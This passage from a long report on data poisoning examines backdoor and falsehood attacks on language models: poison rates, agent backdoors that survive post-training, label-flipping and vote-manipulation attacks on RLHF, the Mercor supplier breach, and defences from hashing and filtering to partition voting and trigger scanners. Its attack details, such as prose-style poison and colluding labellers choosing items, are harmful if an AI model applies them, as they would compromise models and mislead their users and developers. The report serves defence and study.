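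The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At each of four sizes, they trained models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest processed 260 billion tokens. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text as the rule gives. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. Each poisoned document contained a passage of normal text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input.

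The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the output was visibly breaking down. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, but worked about equally well in both.

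Developers therefore cannot dilute the poison by collecting more clean text, at least in this range, and a larger crawl gives attackers more places to put it. But producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant and one of the least useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. Their figure also applies to documents averaging 1,680 tokens. The comments planted by Graf and colleagues averaged 37.5 words, so 250 comments contain much less poisoned text than 250 documents.

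Falsehoods have been harder to compare in this way because they have no trigger and their effect is a matter of degree. Alber and colleagues put AI-written medical misinformation into The Pile, a widely used public collection of training text (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). In their main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which cost $5 to generate, and the resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, reports that the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

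An increase of 4.8% is small compared with a backdoor that works nearly every time, but it affects people who ask ordinary questions and have no reason to suspect anything. Alber and colleagues edited the dataset directly, so their $5 covers writing the articles but not getting them onto pages that a crawler will collect and a filter will keep.

### Whether later training removes the effect

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, summarises a 2024 experiment in which poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three of the four planted behaviours measurably survived post-training on clean data: producing gibberish, favouring a false belief, and revealing the hidden instructions in a prompt. The fourth, a backdoor for jailbreaking, did not last as well. The gibberish attack still had some effect at 0.001% poison.

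Two studies from 2026 reached seemingly opposite results on whether further training removes planted behaviour. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the preference, and more of it in larger models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's address. It survived fine-tuning, preference training and a final stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and survived better in larger models.

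| Study and planted behaviour | Share of pretraining text | Largest model, after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues: preference for a company | 0.1% | 2.6 percentage points above a clean model, down from 19.0 before |
| Hu and colleagues: harmful command when a file path contains a certain company's name | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues: harmful command after a rare string | 0.1% | 10.5% of prompts |
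| Hu and colleagues: harmful command after a rare string | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts, in a single run |

The difference may arise because clean conversations draw on a model's general opinions and can overwrite them, but never contain the trigger and so leave the backdoor intact. That would not explain why clean preference training switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), but made almost no difference in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

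The form of the poison affected how well it survived post-training. Hu and colleagues compared transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger with ordinary prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that stated the rule as a fact. After post-training, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts when the poison was prose and on 3.2% when it was transcripts. The researchers suggest that post-training easily replaces a habit of responding in a certain way but leaves a belief about the world in place.

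The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if the model produced the command in at least one of 32 tries, so the rate for a single try is lower. It also took about 500,000 documents, 200 times as many as the 2,500 in the table's last row. The backdoor barely worked with those 2,500, which contained about as much text as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used (500,000 tokens against 420,000). Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study as evidence that such behaviour survives post-training, which Souly and colleagues had not tested. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can plant a reliable, harmful backdoor in a finished assistant, but developers can't count on post-training to remove a backdoor either.

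### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues are among the few who have searched real datasets for an attack. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, they found a single match among domains with more than ten images. The new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no match in LAION-400M, although about 180 million of its images had changed in some way since the first release. They concluded that they had no evidence that anyone had used the method. The search covered two datasets and one method, and it is now several years old.

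Propaganda aimed at chatbots is better known but harder to interpret. Disinformation researchers suspect that the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites with few human readers, publishes partly for web crawlers, and chatbots have repeated some of its claims. However, many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a repeated claim may come from a page the model has just read. That would be an attack on a deployed model's inputs, which needs different defences. To show that training data was responsible, researchers would have to elicit the claim with web search turned off and, preferably, show that a version of the model trained before the campaign did not make it.

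Some artists openly poison their own pictures with tools such as Nightshade, from the University of Chicago, which alters an image slightly so that a model trained on it learns to connect the caption with the wrong thing. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) cites the laboratory work behind Nightshade, in which fewer than 100 samples were enough to degrade a model's output. The use of such tools is good evidence that people deliberately put poisoned data on the web, but weak evidence of damage to commercial image generators, since their developers may filter out the altered pictures or never collect them.

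### Recorded hashes and provenance

If a dataset is a list of web addresses, its maintainer can record a cryptographic hash of each file when collecting it. A user's software then checks each download against its hash and discards any file that doesn't match. This stops an attacker who buys a domain afterwards from slipping in altered files. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six datasets began to include hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. Three large datasets released later did not include hashes.

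The main drawback of a strict hash check is lost data. Of the 3.3 million images in the smaller dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would discard all the others, though most had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A looser "perceptual" hash ignores small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that matches the original's hash.

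A document that was already poisoned when it was collected and hashed will still pass a hash check, so developers also need provenance records. These records let them give less weight to anonymous sources, and find and remove everything from a source that later turns out to be bad, though they don't show that a document is harmless.

Official advice relies heavily on these measures. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (May 2025) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025). It covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, which is a gradual change in the data a system receives (ADMIN Magazine, *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*).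 It sets out ten steps, starting with checking that sources are trusted, reliable and accurate. Its main recommendations include digital signatures on trusted revisions, tracking of provenance, and secure infrastructure (CDO Magazine, *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems*, 2025).

A digital signature proves who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. An organisation that trains on its own records, or on data from a few known suppliers, can usually verify signatures and check each source for accuracy. These measures help much less with text from millions of websites, because the pages are unsigned and there are too many sources to check.

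### Delayed and randomised snapshots

Timed edits to Wikipedia work because the attacker knows when an article will be copied. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep a malicious edit in place for much longer. Carlini and colleagues estimate that vandalism is caught after 2.5 hours on average, and calculate that random order would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). It would protect fewer against an attacker who kept restoring the edit from new accounts.

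Delaying publication is more thorough. The curator takes the snapshot, waits, and applies the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime before publishing it. On English Wikipedia, editors revert about half of the bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would cut the share that gets through from about 50% to 10%. Accepting corrections from anyone would let an attacker use the waiting period to delete good material.

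Neither measure helps if editors do not recognise a malicious edit, and both are weaker for articles with little activity and languages with few moderators. They also need a curator who controls the snapshot and a community that reviews changes. Common Crawl has no such community, because most of the web has no editors to correct a page before it enters a dataset.

### Filtering and deduplication

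Developers already use filters to discard most of what they crawl. Graf and colleagues found that 94.5% of pages with planted comments failed the filters, compared with 92.8% of the same kind of page with its original comments. The filters assessed each page as a whole, so the planted text made little difference. Removing duplicate documents did not affect how many poisoned pages survived, presumably because two different pages with the same comment are not duplicates.

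A filter has to catch nearly all poisoned documents. The gibberish attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, so if an attacker gets 10,000 into the raw crawl, a cautious developer would want no more than 100 to remain, which requires 99% recall. Precision matters much less here than in a security team's alert queue, because a developer with billions of pages can lose some good ones. However, Carlini and colleagues note that careless filtering tends to remove text by and about marginalised people, which limits how imprecise the filter can be.

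Filters also depend on poisoned documents having recognisable features, such as random characters or chat transcripts in odd places. The most effective poison in the experiment by Hu and colleagues was plain technical prose in 50 styles on thousands of topics, with a trigger that looked like an ordinary file path. Some developers rewrite web pages with a language model before training to improve quality, but this is also less effective against poison that reads like normal text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning.

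Treating parts of a page differently may work better than trying to detect poisoned text. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software could strip out comments or filter them separately from the main article. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from successive crawls to see what visitors have added. Site owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post. WordPress runs 85% of the sampled pages that have comments, so changing its default settings would reach most of them.

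A developer can look for falsehoods in a narrow field by checking the model's answers instead of its training data. Alber and colleagues compared generated medical text with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The comparison caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This check requires a reliable database of facts, which exists for medicine but not for politics.

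### Testing the finished model for triggers

If poison may have got through, the developer can search the trained model for a backdoor. This is difficult because the trigger could be almost any string and normal tests don't reveal the backdoor. In the agent experiment, the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a Microsoft scanner that runs the model and doesn't need to be given the trigger or the planted behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 20%. On six models with a less predictable planted behaviour, writing insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all cases.

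Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that a backdoor's trigger can sometimes be read from the weights without running the model. In two small language models with backdoors added by fine-tuning, the method correctly identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 cases. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had designed the training to mislead it. Doing that requires control of the training run, which someone who only plants documents on the web does not have. The failure is therefore a bigger worry for people who download models than for those who train their own, although Khilar's test does not show that the method would find a backdoor introduced during pretraining.

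Developers who want to evaluate a scanner can practise on a model with a known backdoor, such as Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. The model switches from English to French after a certain Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that simple detectors trained to read the language from the model's internal activity still indicated English through its middle and later layers, so a monitor watching there for signs of French would have given no early warning.

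A scan for triggers cannot find planted falsehoods, which have no trigger, and a clean result does not prove that no triggers are present. Hu and colleagues recommend also checking an agent's commands before they run, since a backdoor does no harm until the agent acts on it.

### Training on separate partitions

All these defences depend on recognising a changed file, a suspicious text or a trigger. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that does not need to recognise any of these. A simple rule assigns each training example to one of many groups, based only on its content. The developer trains a separate model on each group, then puts each question to all the models and uses their most common answer.

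Adding one poisoned document changes one group, so it affects one model and can move at most one vote. In the worst case that vote goes from the winning answer to the runner-up. The winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, which reduces the lead by two. After *k* planted documents, the lead has fallen by at most 2*k*, so the answer cannot have changed if:

**lead ≥ 2*k* + 1**

A guarantee against 250 added documents requires a lead of 501 votes. The developer therefore needs at least 501 models if they all agree, and more in practice because some will disagree. If 90% vote for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, the lead is 80% of the total, and the developer needs about 630 models. If the split is 70% to 30%, the developer needs about 1,250. Altering an existing document counts as two changes, because it may remove the document from one group and add it to another. A guarantee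 against 250 edited Wikipedia articles would therefore require a lead of 1,001 votes.

If an answer wins the vote among the developer's models by a large enough margin, *k* poisoned documents cannot have decided it, so the developer does not need to know whether the data is clean. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2023 paper, points out that this guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would have no effect on a model trained on clean data. But the guarantee holds for only one input at a time. A large margin on a normal question does not guarantee the answer to the same question with a trigger added, so the system has to count the votes again for every input.

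The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. On MNIST, an easily learned set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they could guarantee the same share against nine inserted images.

Ghitu and Wicker extended the method to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of an agent choosing between software tools into 500 groups of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each group. For the median test question, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to produce a different valid tool call. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds, because the 500 models had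 to run in turn. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware.

This guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies began as the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could change every vote at once. Protecting pretraining would require dividing the pretraining text as well. If a developer split the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model into 501 groups, each would hold about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, which is 500 times smaller than the original and far too weak to serve as a modern assistant.

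It may not be possible to guarantee much more protection than partitioning does. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient possible learner needs *n* clean examples to get a question right, and the training set has *N* examples, no defence can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned ones. Partitioning comes within a constant factor of that limit when it uses an equally efficient learner. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results above, because digits can be learned from fewer examples than photographs.

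Fewer partitions could still be useful without the guarantee. The formula assumes that a single document can compromise a model, but Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were not enough. If a backdoor needs more than 100 poisoned documents in each model's training data, then 250 documents spread evenly over five groups would leave only 50 in each and might not backdoor any of the models. Nobody has tested this in pretraining. Ghitu and Wicker tried 20 groups against an attacker who had manipulated 10% of a set of preference data, and the highest success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. For now, partitioning is most practical for small models with a short list of possible answers, such as a spam filter or the part of an agent that chooses which tool to call.

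## Protecting labels, human feedback and the firms that supply them

Most pretraining text comes from strangers, but labels come from people the developer hires, directly or through a supplier, or from customers who rate answers. The developer therefore has more control over who contributes. However, a preference dataset may hold only tens of thousands of examples, so each contributor has far more influence than someone whose forum posts end up in pretraining data. An attacker can corrupt the labels to change the model, or copy them to learn how the developer trains its models, and a firm that is good at catching bad labels may still fail to keep its data secret.

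### How a preference changes a model

A label for a spam filter is the right answer for one message, while labels for an assistant are often comparisons between answers. Somebody writes a prompt, the model produces two answers, and a labeller picks the better one by following written instructions, such as preferring the less harmful answer. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model to score answers. The assistant then answers many prompts, and the training program adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

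The reward model turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

**probability that a labeller prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))**

If a reward model scores response A two points higher than response B, it predicts an 88% chance that a labeller will prefer A. Training on a label that favours A therefore barely changes the scores, while a saboteur's label for B changes them about seven times as much in the opposite direction (0.88 against 0.12). Honest labels on similar pairs counteract that change, so one flipped label usually achieves little. A saboteur can avoid this correction by flipping labels on pairs that contain a trigger, because no honest pair contains it.

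Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the preference pairs themselves, and a related method, KTO, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer.

Like the prompt writer and the labeller, the supplier's managers could interfere, because they can change the instructions. Engineers at either firm may also be able to edit the finished labels, which would let one person alter far more of them than any labeller could.

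### Backdoors planted by labellers

The universal jailbreak mentioned at the start of the report comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). Rando and Tramèr imagined a labeller who writes harmful prompts, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. They simulated this by altering part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and using it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

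Rando and Tramèr corrupted the reward model by poisoning only 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them). When trained on clean data, the model scored the safer answer higher about 75% of the time. After the poisoning, that fell to 44% when the prompt contained the secret word. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a routine test would not have detected the attack. Poisoning only the pairs with the clearest difference worked about as well as poisoning pairs at random.

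The attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, to get the backdoor into the finished assistant. In the last stage the attacker no longer chooses the answers, so the assistant has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the reward model can reward it. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attacker targeted only prompts about one topic, such as murder. A 3% share also partly worked if the developer ran the last stage twice. Model size made no difference.

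Rando and Tramèr thought 5% was probably impractical. That seems right for a single labeller in a large workforce, but it is not much for an intruder who can edit a supplier's database. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the same prompts in both stages, so a careful developer would be harder to attack. Searching the data for harmful prompts would not help defenders find the attack, since developers collect such prompts to teach the model to refuse them.

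Newer experiments also suggest that models do not easily act on a planted preference. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested DPO with 10% poisoned pairs. The attack succeeded on 30% of new prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. Yet both models had learned the preference almost perfectly, assigning the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of pairs. This may be because DPO can make one answer more likely than another without making it likely overall.

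Other recent work is more theoretical. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses an attacker who can flip labels in an existing dataset but cannot add comparisons, and notes that each flip's effect on the final model is indirect and hard to predict. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds comparisons may need many of them.

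### Steering a model with thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes

Users who rate answers are a less obvious risk, because they can only vote on what the model has written. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can get around this restriction. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen false statement about half the time, then upvotes the statement when it appears and downvotes the alternative. If the developer trains on those votes, the model may come to favour the statement even without that prompt.

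In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 came from the simulated attacker.

| What the attacker promoted | Model's choice between two given answers | Model's free answers |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | False claim chosen 65% of the time, up from 5% | No effect |
| Fake financial news | Fake news chosen 81% of the time, up from 34% | No effect |
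| Code that skips a security check | Insecure code chosen 53% of the time | Insecure code in 60% of solutions |

The last column matters most because people rarely ask an assistant to choose between two prepared statements. The false claims did not appear in free answers even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 ratings. When the attacker supplied half of 10,000 ratings, they appeared 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and the ratings only had to make it do so more often. A company that trains a coding assistant on user ratings therefore faces a greater risk than one that trains a general chatbot on them.

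The effect also seems to depend on the training method. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal test with DPO, the model chose the false claim in about 11% of the multiple-choice questions, and the claim appeared in 5% of free answers. They call this comparable to KTO, but the multiple-choice effect was much smaller with DPO.

It is less clear whether a developer can dilute bad votes with good ones. In the fake-news test, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate. This fits the 250-document study's finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite about labellers, but their evidence is weaker because they only repeated the same poisoned prompts and never varied the amount of clean data. A developer should not count on dilution, although 10,000 ratings is a small dataset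 and nobody outside the large AI companies knows what filters they apply.

### Sabotage, carelessness and AI-written labels

There is little public evidence of sabotage. The report of labelling sabotage in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues comes from one anonymous respondent, who did not say how many labels were wrong. The backdoor and voting attacks above were laboratory experiments. As with poisoned documents, the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that sabotage is rare.

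Bad labels often have innocent causes, so a manager who treats every error as an attack will accuse many honest people. Comparisons are often hard to judge, experts are scarce, and labellers have different preferences. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may resist small amounts of poisoned data because it already has to handle so much disagreement among labellers.

The pattern of a labeller's errors is more useful than their number for telling sabotage from carelessness. A careless labeller mislabels all kinds of items, and makes more mistakes on difficult ones or when rushing. A saboteur who wants a particular result mislabels items that share a topic, a company name or an odd string, and may be unusually accurate on the rest.

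Some labellers ask a chatbot for the answer to save time, not to sabotage the data. This can still do more harm than ordinary carelessness, because labellers who use the same chatbot will make the same mistakes, and a majority vote will accept them. The developer also trains its model on a chatbot's answers after paying for human judgment.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. In March 2026 an intruder got into the company's systems through a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects applications to AI models. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of them between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data.

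The extortion group Lapsus$ later said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The group posted samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor (2026) gave its fullest account in June, when it published the results of its investigation.

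| | Mercor's account | Attackers' claims and figures in lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' data | Sensitive information on "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | 211 gigabytes of user records, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents |
| Customers' data | "Very limited" impact, because many customers use their own platforms | Unconfirmed reports of exposed datasets and project details |
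| Employees' data | None | No separate figure |
| Source code | Not mentioned | 939 gigabytes, including internal systems data |

The two columns conflict less than they seem to. The first lawsuit alleged that more than 40,000 people were affected, which is under 1% of five million, so a company could call them a very limited subset. But no public source gives a confirmed total.

The reported data volumes are less well supported than their repetition suggests. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the four-terabyte total as Mercor's finding, but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the law firm Hausfeld about one of the suits, shows that the complaint took its figures from public reporting. Two days after The Next Web's article, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor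 After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) noted that Mercor had not validated the total.

The AI companies worried most that the intruder had copied their methods. A supplier's files can show which data a developer selects, how it instructs labellers and what it is trying to improve. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. Anthropic declined to comment to the *Wall Street Journal* in April (Bindley, 2026).

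Later accounts differ on whether Mercor lost business after the breach. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. But Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended its work with Mercor after a security review, and the headline of an article by Dina (2026), *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, also describes Meta as a lost client. Both could be true if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value before the breach.

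Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April, and Bindley had counted at least seven class actions by 22 April. HR Dive describes four early suits in Northern California, which accuse Mercor of negligence and of failing to train its staff in security. They ask for compensation and court-ordered changes. A Texas suit listed by ComplianceHub.Wiki also names Berrie AI, which makes LiteLLM, and Delve Technologies. Some plaintiffs also object to Mercor's ordinary practices, alleging that it monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor disputes the claims.

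No one has confirmed whether the intruder copied any AI company's datasets or labelling instructions, or how Lapsus$ obtained what it posted. There is no public evidence that anyone changed a label. Mercor's June update and breach notice describe stolen data and do not mention tampering, although an intruder who can download records can sometimes edit them too.

### Several labellers per item

The usual defence against bad labels is to give each item to several people and take the majority answer. Suppose 5% of labellers collude and always choose the wrong answer, everyone else is always right, and the platform assigns items at random. With one label per item, 5% of items end up wrong. With three, at least two of the labellers have to be colluders:

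**3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%**

With five labels, three colluders have to meet on the same item, which happens about 0.12% of the time.

This protection disappears if colluders can choose their items. If 100,000 items get three labels each and colluders supply 5% of the 300,000 labels, they control 15,000. Two labels are enough to decide an item, so by working in pairs they can corrupt 7,500 items.

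| Labels per item | Wrong items, random assignment | Wrong items, colluders choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 8.3% |

Extra labels now make matters worse, because colluders waste none of their votes. The 7.5% is also more than the share that Rando and Tramèr needed for a universal backdoor. A platform that lets labellers choose their tasks should therefore assign items at random within each person's field, and prevent labellers from skipping many items to reach the ones they want. Even under random assignment, two colluders in a field with twenty qualified experts will often be given the same item.

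Labellers can also choose the items they judge if they write the prompts themselves, as they did in the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used. The two researchers point out that a developer could have different people write the prompts and judge the answers. A saboteur could still write prompts containing a trigger, but honest labellers would judge most of them.

Honest mistakes also weaken the vote. If honest labellers are wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three gives the wrong answer on 10.4% of items without any colluders and on 14.5% with them. The colluders add about four percentage points instead of 0.7, because a single colluder can win the vote when one other labeller makes an honest mistake. Clearer instructions reduce honest mistakes, which improves the data and makes collusion less effective.

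### Test questions and reliability scores

Platforms can also mix in hidden test questions whose answers they already know. A labeller who flips the labels on one item in ten at random and meets 30 test questions has a 96% chance of getting at least one wrong. A labeller who flips labels only on items containing a secret word will get them all right, unless a test question contains that word.

Checking a random sample of finished labels has a similar weakness. If reviewers recheck 1% of a dataset like the one Rando and Tramèr used, they will see about two of the 212 flipped comparisons. If they disagree with honest labellers on a quarter of items, those two will be mixed in with more than a hundred ordinary disagreements. A more effective check is to search for unusual words or names that appear in many prompts and compare the labels on those prompts with the rest. A string that occurs 212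 times, nearly always with the more harmful answer marked as better, would be easy to spot.

Weighting labellers' votes by reliability makes better use of them. If labellers make independent mistakes on two-way choices, the best weight for someone who is right a fraction *a* of the time is ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)). A labeller with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, so one labeller at 90% can outvote five at 60%. Weighting works well against careless labellers, but it can help a patient saboteur who earns a high weight on ordinary items and uses it on the few that matter. A platform can cap the weights and calculate them separately for each topic. It can also base them on test questions instead of agreement with the majority, because colluders who vote together can raise each other's agreement scores.

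### Limits on user feedback

Capping the number of ratings from any one account makes voting attacks harder. If the developer accepts at most five ratings per account in each training round, an attacker who needs 200 has to run 40 accounts. That is a real obstacle if each account requires a payment card, but it is easy if an email address is enough. A second cap, on the amount of feedback about one subject in each training round, would also limit an attacker with many accounts, though it would slow genuine corrections.

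In the method that Hillel and colleagues used, the attacker's prompt contained the wording that the attacker later upvoted, so a developer could also discard ratings of answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt. Nobody has reported how well this works, and an attacker could try to get the same answer less directly. It is safer to use ratings only to find answers that need attention and have trained reviewers produce the labels.

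Training on mathematics and code can do without preference labels, because a program can check the answer and supply the reward. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that this leaves an attacker no labels to poison, provided the developer trusts the computers that generate the answers. But someone still has to write the checks, and no program can reliably judge whether a reply is tactful. For data that needs human judgment, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes versions of DPO that allow for a limited number of deliberately flipped labels. Most earlier methods for fixed datasets allowed only for random errors.

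### Limiting what a supplier can lose

None of these checks would have kept Mercor's files secret. According to Mercor, many customers had their work done on their own platforms, which limited what the intruder could reach. A developer can do the same by having the supplier's experts work in a system the developer controls, showing each expert only the instructions for the current task, and blocking bulk downloads. This moves the security work to the developer, so it suits large companies better than small ones.

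Suppliers also hold more personal data than labeling requires. Checking identities helps stop one person from running many accounts, but the interview recordings and identity documents they collect to do this are valuable to thieves. A supplier can delete the documents after the check and keep only a record that the person passed.

After the breach, Mercor said it had audited its third-party software, begun to replace its keys regularly, tightened its cloud and network controls, hired independent researchers to test its defences, and set up round-the-clock monitoring. A customer could ask a supplier for evidence of these measures before signing a contract. The customer should also agree with the supplier on how quickly it must report an intrusion. Mercor emailed its experts in early April, but did not tell individuals until late June which of their data the intruder had taken.

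Using a second supplier lets a developer pause work with the first, as Meta did, without stopping its own work. It also gives another firm a copy of the developer's methods, and both suppliers may depend on the same software.

When a supplier reports a breach, the developer should ask whether labels were changed as well as stolen. If the developer kept hashes of earlier deliveries, it can find any later change to them in minutes. Labels produced during the intrusion have no clean copy to compare against, so trusted reviewers have to relabel a random sample. If the intruder altered 1% of these labels, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered label, but the reviewers will recognise it only if the right answer is clear.

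## Checking downloaded models and fine-tuning datasets before use

A company that downloads a finished model inherits whatever went wrong while somebody else was making it. It usually can't see the training data, the labels or the people who supplied them, so it has to judge the model from the files and from how the model behaves. Three different dangers can arrive in a download:

- A file can contain a program that runs as soon as someone loads the model. This is ordinary malware, and it attacks the computer.
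- The chat template, a short script that assembles the text sent to the model, can add instructions that the user never sees.
- The weights can contain a backdoor, so that the model misbehaves when a trigger appears.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners look for malicious code, while backdoor scanners look for poisoned weights. A malicious template can therefore get past both.

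The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort. The model is loaded only after the files have passed, because loading it would run any malware they contain.

| Check, in order | Code that runs on loading | Instructions in the template | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the publisher and the file's hash | Finds changes made after publication | Finds changes made after publication | Finds changes made after publication |
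| 2. Scan the files without loading them | Finds known patterns, misses disguised ones | Finds them only if the scanner reads templates | Finds nothing |
| 3. Read the chat template | Finds nothing | Finds most, especially with the original to compare | Finds nothing |
| 4. Inspect the weights | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds some kinds of edit |
| 5. Test the model on an isolated machine | Finds malware that acts during the test | Finds them if the test sets them off | Finds it if the test contains the trigger |

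### Confirming the publisher and the file

Some fake models imitate well-known ones. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (May 2026) described a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, copied its description almost word for word, and included a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows machines. According to The Hacker News (2026), the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. Somebody probably inflated those numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. Popularity is therefore poor evidence of safety, and following a link from the developer's website is better than searching for the model by name.

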